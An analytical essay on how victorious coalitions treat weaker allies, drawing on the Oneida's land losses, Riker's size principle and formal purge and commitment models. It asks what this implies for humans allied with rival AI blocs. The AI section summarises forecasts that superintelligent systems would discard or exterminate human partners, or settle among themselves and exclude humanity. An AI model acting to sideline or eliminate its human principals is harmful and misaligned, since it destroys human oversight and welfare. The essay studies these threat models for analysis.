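# What happens to junior partners after a coalition wins, and what it suggests about humans allied with rival AI systems

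## What the claim says and how it could be tested

The Oneida, one of the six nations of the Iroquois (Haudenosaunee) Confederacy in what is now New York State, mostly sided with the American colonists in the War of Independence. According to the National Park Service's *The Oneida Nation in the American Revolution*, they scouted, carried messages, fought at Oriskany in 1777 and sent fifty men to Washington's army at Valley Forge. After the colonists won, the United States promised the Oneida in a 1784 treaty that they would keep the lands they lived on. By 1838 they held about 5,000 acres of a homeland that had once covered about six million, according to the Department of Justice's *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation NY*, a brief to the Supreme Court.

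Their history fits an old suspicion that the stronger members of an alliance, whether people or states, put up with the weaker ones because they need help against a common enemy, and stop sharing once that enemy is defeated. The American political scientist William Riker gave this suspicion its best-known theoretical form in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). His size principle holds that, under stated conditions, coalitions grow only as large as their members believe they need to be to win, so a coalition that has destroyed its enemy is then too big. After looking at the diplomacy that followed the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, Riker concluded that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory". Davis quotes this line and several like it in *Victims of Success?*, a study for a NATO research fellowship, and complains that scholars of international relations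 had come to accept the idea with little empirical research behind it.

### The terms

Riker defined a coalition as a subgroup that can decide for a whole group under rules that all the members accept, as Damiani explains in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (2026), a chapter on Riker's book. That definition suits a legislature, but wars and seizures of power have few such rules. In those cases, the term can refer more loosely to a set of actors who pool their strength against a common opponent and expect a share of what they win.

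A junior partner is a coalition member clearly weaker than the leading member or members. It may still be indispensable, as when a small ally holds the only mountain pass. Victory is the point at which the opponent can no longer contest the result. A limited victory leaves the loser in place, so the winners must keep dealing with it, while a total victory removes the loser from the contest. Riker had total victory in mind when he wrote about winners falling out.

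A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the others lose. A war over a province is close to zero-sum, unlike the trade that usually resumes afterwards. Riker extended the condition to contests that the participants merely experience as pure conflict, and he assumed that the winners of a total war would keep thinking in zero-sum terms for some time afterwards. The claim depends heavily on this assumption, because allies who see gains in working together after the war have less reason to begrudge each other a share.

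A minimum winning coalition wins, but would stop winning if any one member left. Suppose a contest involves 100 units of strength, and a side needs more than half of them to win. An enemy has 40, a leading ally has 40, a second ally has 12 and a third has 8. The leading ally and the second ally form a minimum winning coalition, because they have 52 between them and neither can win without the other. If the third ally joins, the total rises to 60 but the result stays the same.

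Once the enemy is gone, the three allies form a grand coalition, meaning one that includes everyone still in the game, so there is nobody outside it to take anything from. They have 60 units of strength among them, so anything above 30 is a majority, and the leading ally has 40 by itself. The second ally was essential during the war but is no longer needed, although its own strength has not changed.

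### Quarrels among the strong and losses for the weak

The outcome in that example depends on its numbers. If the enemy again has 40 units, but the rest are divided among two large allies with 28 and 27 and a small one with 5, the two large allies can win the war without the small one. Once the enemy is gone, a majority takes 31 units. Neither large ally has that many alone, but either can reach a majority by joining with the small ally, so both now have a reason to seek its support.

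So it matters what people mean when they say that coalitions fall apart after they win. They may mean break-up, in which former allies stop cooperating, regardless of which of them suffers. In the usual form, the strongest victors quarrel. Davis looks for two signs of break-up. One is balancing, in which an ally tries to gather arms or partners against another. The other is a failure to agree on the spoils because each ally fears that the other will gain more. Neither sign shows how the weaker members fared.

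Shedding occurs when stronger partners remove, sideline or shortchange a junior partner after victory. They may exclude the junior by expelling it from the ruling council, annexing its territory or killing it. Or the junior may survive, perhaps even as an ally in name, but receive less than its partners promised. Either can happen while the leading victors remain on excellent terms with one another. Their good terms may even make shedding easier, since the junior then has nobody to turn to.

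The Oneida case is mostly one of underpayment, and it shows how responsibility for underpayment can be spread across governments. The United States made the promise, but New York State bought the land. According to the Department of Justice, federal officials warned the state in 1795 that it could not extinguish Iroquois title without a federal treaty, but the state kept buying. *Land of the Oneidas* (2023), a history of the territory, adds that the federal government knew of the largest purchase, of 132,000 acres that same year, and was not prepared to enforce its own law. Nobody in the national government had to decide to cheat an ally, because failing to stop the state was enough.

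The standard example in the literature on alliances is the collapse of the coalition that beat Germany in 1945. That was mainly a split between the United States and Britain on one side and the Soviet Union on the other. The Soviet Union was hardly a junior partner to be discarded, since its army already controlled most of eastern Europe. According to Davis, the two sides quarrelled over how to organise Europe, above all over Stalin's refusal to allow free elections in the countries his army held. Britain, much the weaker of the two western powers, fits the pattern of a junior partner losing out slightly better, because Davis says that keeping its close link with Washington meant losing its empire. However, he treats that loss as the result of a choice the British made because they saw the Soviet Union as the greater threat to their values.

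Davis examined five winning coalitions of great powers between 1814 and 1945 and found clear evidence of a member balancing against a former ally only in the last. This is strong evidence against the idea that victors regularly turn on each other, but much weaker evidence against the claim about junior partners, because Davis deliberately left out small and medium powers. The Cold War was likewise a split between great powers, so it doesn't show that coalitions discard their weak members.

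### What would count against the claim

Riker said that if the leaders of a coalition know it is larger than it needs to be, they should make "strenuous efforts" to shrink it, and that the size principle is false to the extent that they do not. The clearest test is a grand coalition, because its leaders must know they have members to spare. Damiani points to a weakness in the more realistic version of the principle, in which leaders only estimate how many members they need. When a coalition turns out too large, a defender can always reply that its leaders were unsure of the numbers, so no observation could refute this version.

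The claim about junior partners can also be made to fit either outcome. If the strong discard a junior, the claim looks right; if they keep it, one can say they must still have needed it. Testing the claim requires specifying, before looking at the outcome, what the strong partner needed from the weak one and whether victory ended that need. A junior that prospers because its patron fears a new enemy contradicts the statement that victors shed their juniors, but is consistent with the reasoning behind it. A junior that keeps or improves its position when the strong partner had no further use for it and could easily have dispossessed it counts against both.

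Coalitions that last also count against the claim, though how strongly depends on how much time one allows for a breakup. The alliance that defeated Napoleon survived in some form until the Crimean War in the 1850s. Every alliance ends if one waits long enough, so Davis is right to reject "it ended eventually" as an ad hoc defense of the claim unless a mechanism explains the delay. Even a lasting alliance between the leading powers does not show that its junior members did well, so their position has to be examined separately.

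Timing alone does not establish the cause either. Davis first checks whether the outcome matches the prediction, then traces how it came about. He does not count the war between Prussia and Austria, which began within two years of their joint victory over Denmark in 1864. It looks like a case of victors fighting over the spoils, but he argues that the Danish duchies stood in for an older conflict over who would unify Germany. A less demanding reader would count it. Any tally of such cases will depend on judgements like this one, so it is worth asking whether the analyst would have judged each case the same way if the result had pointed in the other direction.

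The hardest test is to identify losses that would have happened without victory. The Oneida's neighbours provide an unusually good comparison. The Americans treated the Onondaga and the Cayuga as defeated enemies, and New York bought most of the land of all three nations in the late 1780s. The Onondaga and the Cayuga kept 64,000 acres each, while the Oneida kept 250,000 acres according to *Land of the Oneidas*, or about 300,000 according to the Department of Justice. Fighting on the winning side therefore seems to have helped the Oneida, although these figures don't account for how much land each nation had held before, and individual Oneidas had fought on both sides.

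But allies and enemies alike lost most of what they had. New York wanted to head off rival claims to the region and to pay its debts by reselling the land at a profit, motives that had little to do with who had helped whom. According to the National Park Service's *State of New York Treaties and Land Transactions with the Oneida*, the federal government was "either unable or unwilling" to stop the state. Smithsonian magazine's *Native Nations Fought in the American Revolution to Protect Their Ancestral Lands* quotes Heather Bruegl, a historian and citizen of the Oneida Nation of Wisconsin, who calls the Revolution "really a war about land and access to it". The British had not been safe patrons either, since their negotiator, Sir William Johnson, had pushed the colonial boundary deep into Oneida country in 1768.

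A British victory might have left in place a government with some reason to hold the settlers back, but nobody can observe that outcome. The comparison does support the claim that a treaty promise to a weak ally can fail within a few years. It gives much less support to the idea that victory caused the loss. How well the Oneida did also depends on the baseline. They did terribly compared with what they were promised in 1784 or with their position before the war, but somewhat better, at least at first, than the neighbours who had picked the losing side.

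### The question about AI systems

An AI bloc is a group of AI systems, with any humans attached to it, that acts as one side in a rivalry. If rival blocs need human help while they compete, what happens to the humans when one bloc wins, or when the blocs settle with each other? Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a possible stage in an AI-run industrial build-up at which superintelligences (systems far more capable than any person) coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. Kokotajlo expects that by default this leads to human extinction, because the AI could pursue its goals better without people, though he gives odds of roughly 25 to 30 per cent to a future in which international agreements and hardware checks prevent it. Humans might fare no better if the blocs settle. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect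 advanced AI to be fatal, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, since humans cannot reason reliably about such systems' code and so cannot take part in their agreements. In the arithmetic used earlier, the allies with 28 and 27 units would come to terms, and the one with 5 would lose its chance to play them off against each other.

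The evidence on this question is all indirect. Formal models can show who would discard whom under exact assumptions, but their results may not hold if the assumptions change, and Riker's own principle in its strict form requires perfectly informed players. Histories of particular alliances reveal motives and broken promises, but writers tend to pick the dramatic cases. Counts of many coalitions reduce that bias but require reducing each complicated history to a single outcome. Arguments about AI deal with the right actors, but they are forecasts. No AI bloc has yet won such a contest with human partners, so evidence from kings, parties and states applies to AI only by analogy. The analogy could mislead in either direction. Past victors often still needed the labour, territory or votes of their weaker allies, while advanced AI systems might not need anything similar from people. But AI systems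 might also be able to make verifiable commitments, which are promises that the other party can check in advance will be kept, for example by inspecting the system that makes them. The Oneida had no such way to check the promises of the state of New York.

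## Riker's argument that winning coalitions shrink

Riker built his argument on the theory of games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944. In its strict form, his size principle holds that only minimum winning coalitions occur. *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* sets out the conditions for this. The game has many players and is zero-sum. The players can make side payments, meaning they can hand over part of their gains to attract or keep a partner. Riker used the term broadly, to include promises about future policy and even threats of reprisal. The players are also rational, which for Riker meant that they choose the larger payoff and above all want to win. Finally, they have perfect information, so each knows what the others have done.

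Riker starts from the value of a coalition, which is the total its members can secure if everyone outside unites against them. Because the game is zero-sum, a coalition worth 30 leaves everyone else 30 worse off, and a coalition of all the players is worth nothing. If the value falls as a coalition grows beyond the size it needs to win, its existing members do best to stop at that size. The same holds if the value stays level, since a smaller coalition splits the same prize among fewer people. If the value first rises and then falls, the argument rules out only coalitions larger than the size at which the value peaks.

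### The step from games to war

Riker extended this argument to war. In a passage that Davis quotes, he wrote that total victory, by removing the losers, "transforms a (probably minimal) winning coalition into a grand coalition". Winners who keep their "zero-sum habits of thought", he argued, will reject this worthless coalition and begin to squabble.

Riker saw the same thing in American party politics. After the War of 1812, the Federalist Party all but disappeared, and nearly everyone in national politics belonged to the Democratic-Republicans. Riker argued that such a party is of little use to its members, because it contains opposed interests and cannot satisfy one without offending another. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, he drove out some members and confronted others, which Riker read as an attempt to cut the party down to a useful size. In this account, the leaders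 choose which interest to satisfy, and the factions they offend may leave, whether they are weak or strong.

Early readers doubted the zero-sum assumption. The game theorist Martin Shubik, who refereed the manuscript for Yale University Press, thought that pure conflict describes only a limited stretch of a political relationship that may go on indefinitely, although he believed much of the analysis would hold without the assumption. Richard Fagen, reviewing the book in 1963, thought the assumption suited legislatures better than international politics. Damiani reports that Riker himself added a condition that no decision may be so harsh that the losers would rather leave the body than accept it. Outvoted members of a parliament usually accept the decision, but a state that its former allies have pushed out can rearm or find new allies.

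Riker defends his argument by saying that victors may still experience their situation as pure conflict. The prediction then depends on their state of mind, which the theory does not explain.

### Which ally goes

Suppose that allies A, B and C have strengths of 26, 20 and 8, and that their enemy has 46. A side needs more than half of the total of 100 to win. A and B have only 46 together, so they need C. Once the enemy is gone, the total is 54 and a side needs more than 27 to win. No ally has that much alone, but any two do. To put a value on each pair, suppose also that the winners can take from the loser an amount equal to its strength.

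| Winning pair | Combined strength | Ally left out | Taken from that ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 46 | C | 8 |
| A and C | 34 | B | 20 |
| B and C | 28 | A | 26 |

Each pair is a minimum winning coalition, but Riker also ranked such coalitions by their total strength. When the two smaller of three groups can win together, he gave their coalition the highest value and the coalition of the two larger groups the lowest. Here, B and C would ally and drop A, the strongest ally. C, the weakest, is in the best position because it belongs to both of the more valuable pairs.

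Side payments make the outcome less certain, because A has a great deal to lose and will bid for a partner. Suppose A demands 1 unit for joining a pair, B demands 7 and C demands 19. Any two players' demands then add up to exactly what they can take as a pair, so no player prefers one partner to the other. Any of the three pairs could form, including the one that leaves out C, although C can demand the most because the pairs that include it take more from the player left out. Riker knew of this difficulty. He thought one of the few lessons game theorists had drawn from the three-person game was that "the winning coalition is unpredictable on the theoretical grounds".

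If the allies' strengths are instead 30, 16 and 8, A and B still have 46 together, so they need C just as much during the war. After victory, A's 30 units are a majority of the 54 that remain, so A needs no partner, and B and C cannot stop it even together. C contributed the same amount to the war as in the first example, but it now depends on A's goodwill, whereas before it could support whichever ally offered it the most.

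These predictions also assume that the allies know exactly how strong everyone is. B and C would beat A by only 28 to 26, a dangerously small margin in a real war. Riker accepted that uncertainty makes coalitions larger. In his example, two blocs of 48 loyal members each compete for five uncommitted players, and each bloc needs three of them for a majority of 101. He argued that the bloc with more money should make offers to four or five, since any offer might fail. By the same reasoning, a cautious B might prefer to ally with A against C, and C might hesitate to join B if nothing would stop B from turning on it next. The size principle therefore implies that the coalition will shrink, but not that it will drop its weakest member.

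In one of Riker's own cases, the strongest contender, Andrew Jackson, was shut out. No candidate won a majority in the presidential election of 1824, so the House of Representatives chose the president in 1825, with one vote for each of the 24 states. Riker credited Jackson with 11 states, John Quincy Adams with 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay with 3 each. Clay could not stand in the House vote, which was limited to three candidates. As support shifted, Adams rose to 9 states and Clay to 4, which together made the 13 needed to win. Adams became president and Clay became his Secretary of State. The result fits Riker's principle, but Adams, Clay and Crawford were all hostile to Jackson, which could explain the outcome without the principle.

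### Paying to stay

In his derivation, Riker focuses on what the remaining members gain by expelling someone. Robert Butterworth, in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions* (1971), asked how the threatened member would respond. Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, works through Butterworth's example, a zero-sum game with five equally strong players. A coalition of four takes 20 from the fifth player, or 5 for each member. A coalition of three takes 30 from the other two, or 10 for each member. Three members of the larger coalition therefore gain 5 each by expelling the fourth, who goes from winning 5 to losing 15.

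The fourth member can do better by paying to stay. If he gives each of the other three 6 units, they receive 11 apiece, more than they would get by expelling him, and he loses 13 instead of 15. The coalition stays above the minimum size because the member it doesn't need pays the others to keep him.

Riker replied in the same journal issue with *Comment on Butterworth* (1971). He argued that three players who receive 11 each have 33 in total, but under the rules a coalition of three is worth only 30. This reply is unconvincing because the rules fix what three players can win without help, and here the fourth player is adding his own money.

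Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith gave a better answer in an unpublished 1975 paper. They required that no group within a coalition receive less than it could win by itself. Butterworth's arrangement fails this test because the fourth player and two of the players he pays receive only 9 together, but could win 30 by throwing out the remaining member. The threatened player therefore has a better option than paying. McKelvey and Smith proved that, under this requirement, winning coalitions are minimal in a class of games where all players are equally strong and each addition to a minimum winning coalition lowers the average share.

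By then Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, had reached a similarly favourable conclusion using a version of the "bargaining set", a method for checking whether a member can answer another member's threat to form a different coalition. But he found that the forces pushing coalitions towards the minimum size do not necessarily keep them there. Riker (1977), in *The Minimum Winning Coalition*, also drew on the bargaining set and thanked Smith for pointing out its relevance.

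In *Hollow Victory*, Hardin (1976) argued that Riker's proof holds only for a very restricted class of games. When the players are interchangeable, the proof requires that members of a losing coalition do no better together than each would do alone against everyone else. Butterworth's game breaks this condition because one player alone loses 20, but two losers together lose only 30. If the two lost 40 instead, expelling the fourth member would gain the other three a total of 25 and lose him exactly 25. No payment he could make to keep his place would then leave everyone better off. With three players, the condition always holds because a single loser has no one to join. It is harder to meet when the winners could drop several members who might then help one another.

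A junior partner's position depends a lot on whether it can join another coalition. Butterworth's fourth player can threaten to join two of the others because all five are equally strong. C has no such threat when A holds 30 of the 54 units. It can still offer A a payment, which A has reason to accept if it is worth more than what A could seize. Hardin gives an example in which a fourth member loses 28 so that its three partners can have 26 each, and the three would be worse off if they evicted it. A junior in that position avoids expulsion but takes a heavy loss, which a count of the coalition's members would not show.

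### Votes in Congress and on the Supreme Court

Hardin also tested the principle against votes in the US House of Representatives and found that they overwhelmingly violate it. He used data from David Koehler, who had argued that the principle explained House voting. Hardin estimated that the winning side's share probably averaged near 74 per cent, far above a bare majority, and more than a fifth of House votes were nearly unanimous.

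These figures count against the idea that politicians generally aim for the smallest majority they can get. They are weaker evidence against Riker's theorem, which assumes that winners gain exactly what losers lose, because many bills do not work that way. Hardin himself concluded that the House does not usually play that kind of game. If allies after a war do not play it either, the proof gives no reason to expect their coalition to shrink.

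David Rohde's study of the Supreme Court comes closer to testing the effect of an outside threat. Rohde counted the justices who joined each majority opinion and separated cases that threatened the Court from those that did not. Compared with what chance would predict, large and unanimous groups were more common in the threatening cases, and bare majorities were more common in the others. This is roughly what we would expect if a common danger holds oversized coalitions together. However, Hardin pointed out that the data did not support the size principle when all the cases were taken together, that Rohde's sorting of cases was subjective, and that groups of eight and nine were also unusually common when there was no threat.

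### New leaders and the backers they replace

Selectorate theory, a related argument about domestic politics, explains why a new ruler might abandon the people who put him in power. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out a version of it. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. According to Damiani, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita came to the University of Rochester as a professor in 1972 and was close to Riker there.

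The leader can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards for her supporters. In the paper's example, a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, so they would prefer the public good. Members of a small coalition are therefore much better off than people outside it.

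A challenger can promise generous rewards to those who help him take power, but he cannot commit to keeping them in his coalition afterwards. He and the selectorate learn who his most natural supporters are only after he takes office, and he then builds his lasting coalition from them. Each original backer's chance of a place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate (W/S), so with a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 100, it is one in ten. The others get a single large payment and then lose their private rewards, even if the challenger could not have won without them.

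In the 2002 model, a challenger needs W supporters to take office and keeps W supporters afterwards, so he replaces members without reducing their number. In a domestic version of Riker's argument, he would instead take power with a broad coalition and trim it once he felt secure. In the model's equilibrium, the incumbent always survives, because her supporters foresee what a challenger would do and stay loyal. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that under a different rule for removing leaders, an incumbent would keep more supporters than she needs, to make it harder for a rival to lure away enough of them.

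The model also gives every member of the selectorate equal weight, so a backer's danger comes from how many people could replace him, not from being weaker than the others. If the leader needs ten supporters, a backer has an even chance of staying when there are 20 people to choose from, and one chance in a hundred when there are 1,000.

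## Models in which partners can eliminate one another

In selectorate theory, a challenger cannot credibly promise to keep the people who put him in power. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) extends this problem to every member of a ruling group. The paper is about dictatorships and juntas, where no court or constitution can enforce a bargain. Allies who have just won a war often face the same problem.

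### How the game works

Each player has a fixed amount of power, which could stand for guns or political influence. The game starts with everyone in the ruling coalition. A subgroup can take over if its power exceeds a given share, α, of the current coalition's total. When α is one half, the subgroup only needs more power than the other members combined. It then removes the other members, who get nothing and can never return. The survivors face the same choice, and removals continue until no subgroup is both able and willing to carry out another. Whoever is left divides the prize, for example in proportion to power.

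Players cannot make binding promises about how to divide the prize or about sparing a partner later, so before joining a purge, a player has to consider whether it would survive the next one. A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that could remove the other members and would then be self-enforcing itself. The definition is recursive and starts with a single player, which is self-enforcing because nobody is left to remove it.

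If two players have strengths 4 and 3, the stronger removes the weaker and takes everything. Only an exact tie prevents this, so pairs are almost never stable under majority rule.

In a game where players A, B and C have power of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them outweigh the third. If B and C removed A, B's share would rise from 33 to 44 per cent, but C would then remove B. B foresees this and refuses to take part. The weaker member of any other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay. A trio is unstable only when one member outweighs the other two together, since that member can remove them without help.

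Acemoglu and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, a coalition is stable when the smaller coalitions that could take it over would themselves be unstable. If several stable subgroups could take over, the one with the least total power does so, because its members get the largest shares that way.

### Removing the strongest or the weakest

With four players, the outcome depends on how the strongest compares with the others. Suppose the powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10, so that a subgroup needs more than 11 of the 22 units to win. The player with 10 cannot win alone, but it outweighs any two of the others. If it joined two of them to remove the third, it could then remove both partners, so nobody will join it. The other three have 12 units together and are stable as a trio, so they remove the strongest player.

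With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest players eliminate the weakest instead. They can stay together safely because the 4 and the 7 together outweigh the 10. No other trio is stable, because one member would outweigh the other two combined.

This second outcome conflicts with Riker's size principle. The smallest winning coalition would combine the members with 2 and 10 units, for 12 of the 23. But the member with 10 units would then eliminate the member with 2, who therefore has no reason to join. The coalition that forms has 21 units and would still win without the member with 4. It is larger than it needs to be to win because its members need protection from one another.

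### The gap between the two strongest allies

After their enemy's defeat, the allies A, B and C from the previous section have strengths of 26, 20 and 8. In this model, all three survive because one member of each pair would refuse to attack. Riker's ranking instead favoured an alliance of B and C against A.

| Possible attackers | Ally they could remove | What would follow | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
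| A and B | C | A removes B | B |
| A and C | B | A removes C | C |
| B and C | A | B removes C | C |

B protects C out of self-interest, because B would be alone with A if C disappeared. If A, B and C have strengths of 30, 16 and 8, A is stronger than the other two combined and removes both.

With three allies under majority rule, C is safe as long as its strength exceeds the gap between A and B. In the example where A has 26 and B has 20, the gap is 6, so C is safe with 8. If A has 30 and B has 16, the gap is 14 and 8 is no longer enough. C can therefore lose its safety simply because A gains more from the war than B does. B's safety depends on the same condition, because A can eliminate both allies once it is stronger than the two combined. So in this model, when three allies have unequal strength, the two stronger ones never eliminate the weakest and then live together in peace.

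Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning influenced the settlements after both world wars. They write that peacemakers found small states attractive because such states could combine to contain a larger one but could not become dominant themselves. This interpretation does not test the model.

A very weak ally gets no such protection. Suppose a fourth ally, D, has a strength of 1. A, B and C are already stable without it, so they remove it. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, proves that adding players with sufficiently little power never changes who ends up ruling. Those players therefore end up with nothing.

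How much power a junior partner needs to survive depends on the other members. In one example, five players have powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21, and the players with 2, 20 and 21 form the coalition that survives. The two strongest could win by themselves, but they would not be stable as a pair. The weakest player's 2 units are enough to cover the gap of 1 between them, and it takes a smaller share than the player with 10 or 15 would. If it had only half a unit, it could not cover the gap, and the players with 10, 15 and 20 would take over instead.

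### When more power does harm

The same example shows how a player can lose by becoming stronger. If the top player's power rises from 21 to 40 and the others' power stays the same, it still cannot win alone. But it now has more power than any two of the others combined, so nobody can safely join it in a trio. The players with 10, 15 and 20 form the ruling coalition instead. The strongest player, which had received 49 per cent of the prize, now gets nothing. The player with 2 also loses its place, although its power has not changed.

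A player in this position might do better by giving up some of its power. In the earlier game with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, if the strongest player could cut its power to 4.5 before the game began, it would form a stable trio with the players with 3 and 4 and receive 39 per cent of the prize. The player with 5 would be eliminated instead. Cutting its power only to 6 would not help, because the players with 3, 4 and 5 would still be the stable trio with the least combined power.

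When the players are nearly equal, so that a larger group always outweighs a smaller one, majority rule allows stable coalitions of only 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, with each size one more than twice the previous one. A group of four is unstable because three members can remove the fourth, leaving a stable group of three. Groups of five and six also contain a trio that can take over. A group of seven is stable because it takes at least four members to outweigh the rest, and a remaining group of four, five or six would be unstable.

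These sizes can work against the strong. In a group of five members with nearly equal power, the three weakest remove the two strongest, because that leaves each survivor with the largest possible share. The sizes also mean that, under majority rule, adding or removing one member always makes a stable coalition unstable. Acemoglu and colleagues use this result to interpret the executions that followed deaths in Stalin's Politburo. In a wartime alliance, a late recruit may therefore put earlier members at risk.

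### Short-sighted partners

In 2009 the same three economists extended their model to an unlimited number of rounds to examine the economist Gordon Tullock's conjecture that juntas end in one-man rule. They found that the conjecture holds when the players are short-sighted enough. More patient players stop earlier, for the same reason that B protects C. In this model, the ruling coalition is larger under a dictatorship than in a democracy, where members can rely on agreements and a minimum winning coalition is enough.

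Whether B gains by helping to remove C depends on how soon A turns on B and how much B values future income. If the allies with 26, 20 and 8 collect their shares every year, removing C raises B's share from 37 to 43 per cent. If A then removes B a year later, B gains overall only if it values next year's income at less than about 15 per cent of this year's, and few governments are that impatient. But if A would need ten years to turn on B, B gains if it values each year's income at less than about 83 per cent of the previous year's, as a ruler who doubts he will last the decade might well do.

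People may also have to learn to look ahead. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, a dissertation on related models, reports that participants in an experiment with a simplified version of the game became more strategic over time. Wartime allies seldom get such repeated practice, so the early rounds of such an experiment may be a better guide to their behaviour than the later ones.

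### How much depends on the assumptions

C's protection depends on B's fear of A, which in turn depends on several features of the model. One is that a bare majority of power is enough for a purge. In many real conflicts the defender has an advantage, and an attacker needs clear superiority. This can leave C exposed by making A and B safe from each other. If an attack required 60 per cent of the current coalition's power, for example, A could not remove B after C was gone, because A has only 57 per cent of their combined power. B could therefore safely help A remove C. The same is true for any threshold between about 57 and 85 per cent. Above that, even A and B together cannot remove C.

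The assumption that power is fixed is also questionable, since victors often gain strength from what they take. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) restates the model so that a removed player's power passes to the survivors in proportion to their own. This changes none of the outcomes, because the survivors' relative strengths stay the same. But A and B could agree on a different division. If A took 1 of C's units and B took 7, each would have 27, and neither could remove the other. They can equalize their power this way whenever C has at least as much power as the gap between them, which is almost exactly the condition that was supposed to keep C safe. A slight later gain by either side would upset this balance. The dissertation on related models also found that self-enforcement can fail when power changes with the share a player receives.

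The model also assumes that the stronger side always wins. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) drops this assumption in a three-player model where chance partly decides each conflict. In that model, two players may join forces even though both foresee that they will turn on each other after winning. To see why B might take this risk, suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength. A and B beat C 85 per cent of the time, and B then beats A 43 per cent of the time. B therefore has a 37 per cent chance of ending up with everything, which equals the share it would have kept by leaving C alone. Any loss from fighting would still deter B, but a small extra advantage, such as catching A unprepared, could make attacking worthwhile.

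Acemoglu and colleagues made removal permanent to keep the model manageable. If exiles could return or defeated states could rearm, B would have less to fear from a later fight with A, and so less reason to protect C. The effort and losses involved in removing an ally, by contrast, make C safer. When A has 30 units and the others 16 and 8, removing C alone would raise A's share only from 56 to 65 per cent. A might not think this worth a war, although a war against so weak an ally might also take little effort. Every refusal in the table also assumes that two allies cannot make a binding promise not to fight each other later, since a pair that could would be free to remove the third.

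The evidence for the model is still thin. One inference from the model is that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. Egorov and Sonin think the model fits a study by Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, which found that African ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups in proportion. Large coalitions count against the idea that rulers keep only as many partners as they need to win. However, a ruler might include many groups simply to prevent revolts, and the model assumes proportional shares rather than explaining them.

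That assumption leaves out the possibility that strong partners take most of a weak one's share of the spoils without eliminating it. B needs C to survive with its strength intact but does not need C to be well rewarded, so A and B could agree to divide most of C's share between them and leave its army alone. C would have no good response, because joining either of them against the other would leave it alone with a stronger partner.

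## Why promises made before victory lose their force

In the last example, C's allies could take most of its share even if they had promised it more. While a war lasts, a junior partner can enforce a promise by threatening to go home, make a separate peace or join the enemy. After victory it can no longer make those threats, and victory often comes before the promise is due to be kept.

This is a commitment problem, which arises when someone can't credibly promise to do something because they will later have both the power and the motive not to do it. The political scientist James Fearon used it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why two states might fight a war that leaves both worse off. Suppose one state is growing stronger. Once it is strong, it will demand as much as its rival would concede to avoid a war. It would like to prevent an attack now by promising restraint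 later, but nobody can hold it to that promise. The most it can do is concede everything in dispute today. If the rival faces a steep decline and war would do it little enough harm, even that concession won't be enough, and the rival will attack while it still can. Fearon stresses that this can happen even when neither side misjudges the other's motives.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a more general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives what it could secure by force. In one example, a war would destroy a fifth of the prize and both states are very patient. The declining state then prefers to fight now if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

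Fearon and Powell's reasoning about adversaries also applies to allies. Victory itself shifts the balance between them, because the leading ally no longer needs the junior partner. A junior partner that foresees this has reason to press its claims or change sides before the war is won.

### What the junior can get afterwards

Suppose a leading ally promises its junior partner 25 units of a prize worth 100. After victory, the junior could fight for the whole prize, with a 10 per cent chance of winning, but would use up resources worth 5 units in doing so. It would win 10 units on average and lose 5, so fighting is worth 5 units to it. The victor can therefore give the junior 5 units instead of 25 and keep the other 20, and the junior would do no better by fighting.

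The victor's threat to fight is believable because it would keep 75 under the promise but could expect 90 from a war. It would rather fight than honor the promise in full if its losses from the war were less than 15. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, identify this kind of mismatch between a side's peacetime share and its military strength as a key cause of war. Here the junior can remove the mismatch by giving way. The victor then keeps 95, more than it could expect from fighting, and the two remain at peace.

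The victor may still prefer to eliminate a junior partner it has to guard against. If guarding costs the victor 10 in all and a war would cost it 3, the victor keeps 85 if it pays the junior and guards against it, but can expect 87 if it fights. Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war, and quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

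The junior partner may also lose its share gradually. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which each piece of territory a state gives up weakens it and so invites another demand. If strength changes smoothly with territory, the two sides never fight, because each demand is just small enough that the weaker side does no worse by conceding than by fighting.

### Help the victor still wants

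So far the example assumes that the allies have no further dealings. If the victor will want the junior's help again, it must weigh the 20 it saves by breaking its promise against the help it loses. Let v be the value of that help in each period, and d the weight the victor gives to the next period compared with the present one. The lost help is worth v × d in the next period, v × d² in the one after, and so on, which adds up to v × d/(1 − d). The victor keeps its promise if this total is at least 20.

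With d = 0.9, future help is worth nine times v, so v must be at least about 2.2 a period. With d = 0.5, future help is worth only v, so v must be at least 20. A victor may have a low d because it is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last.

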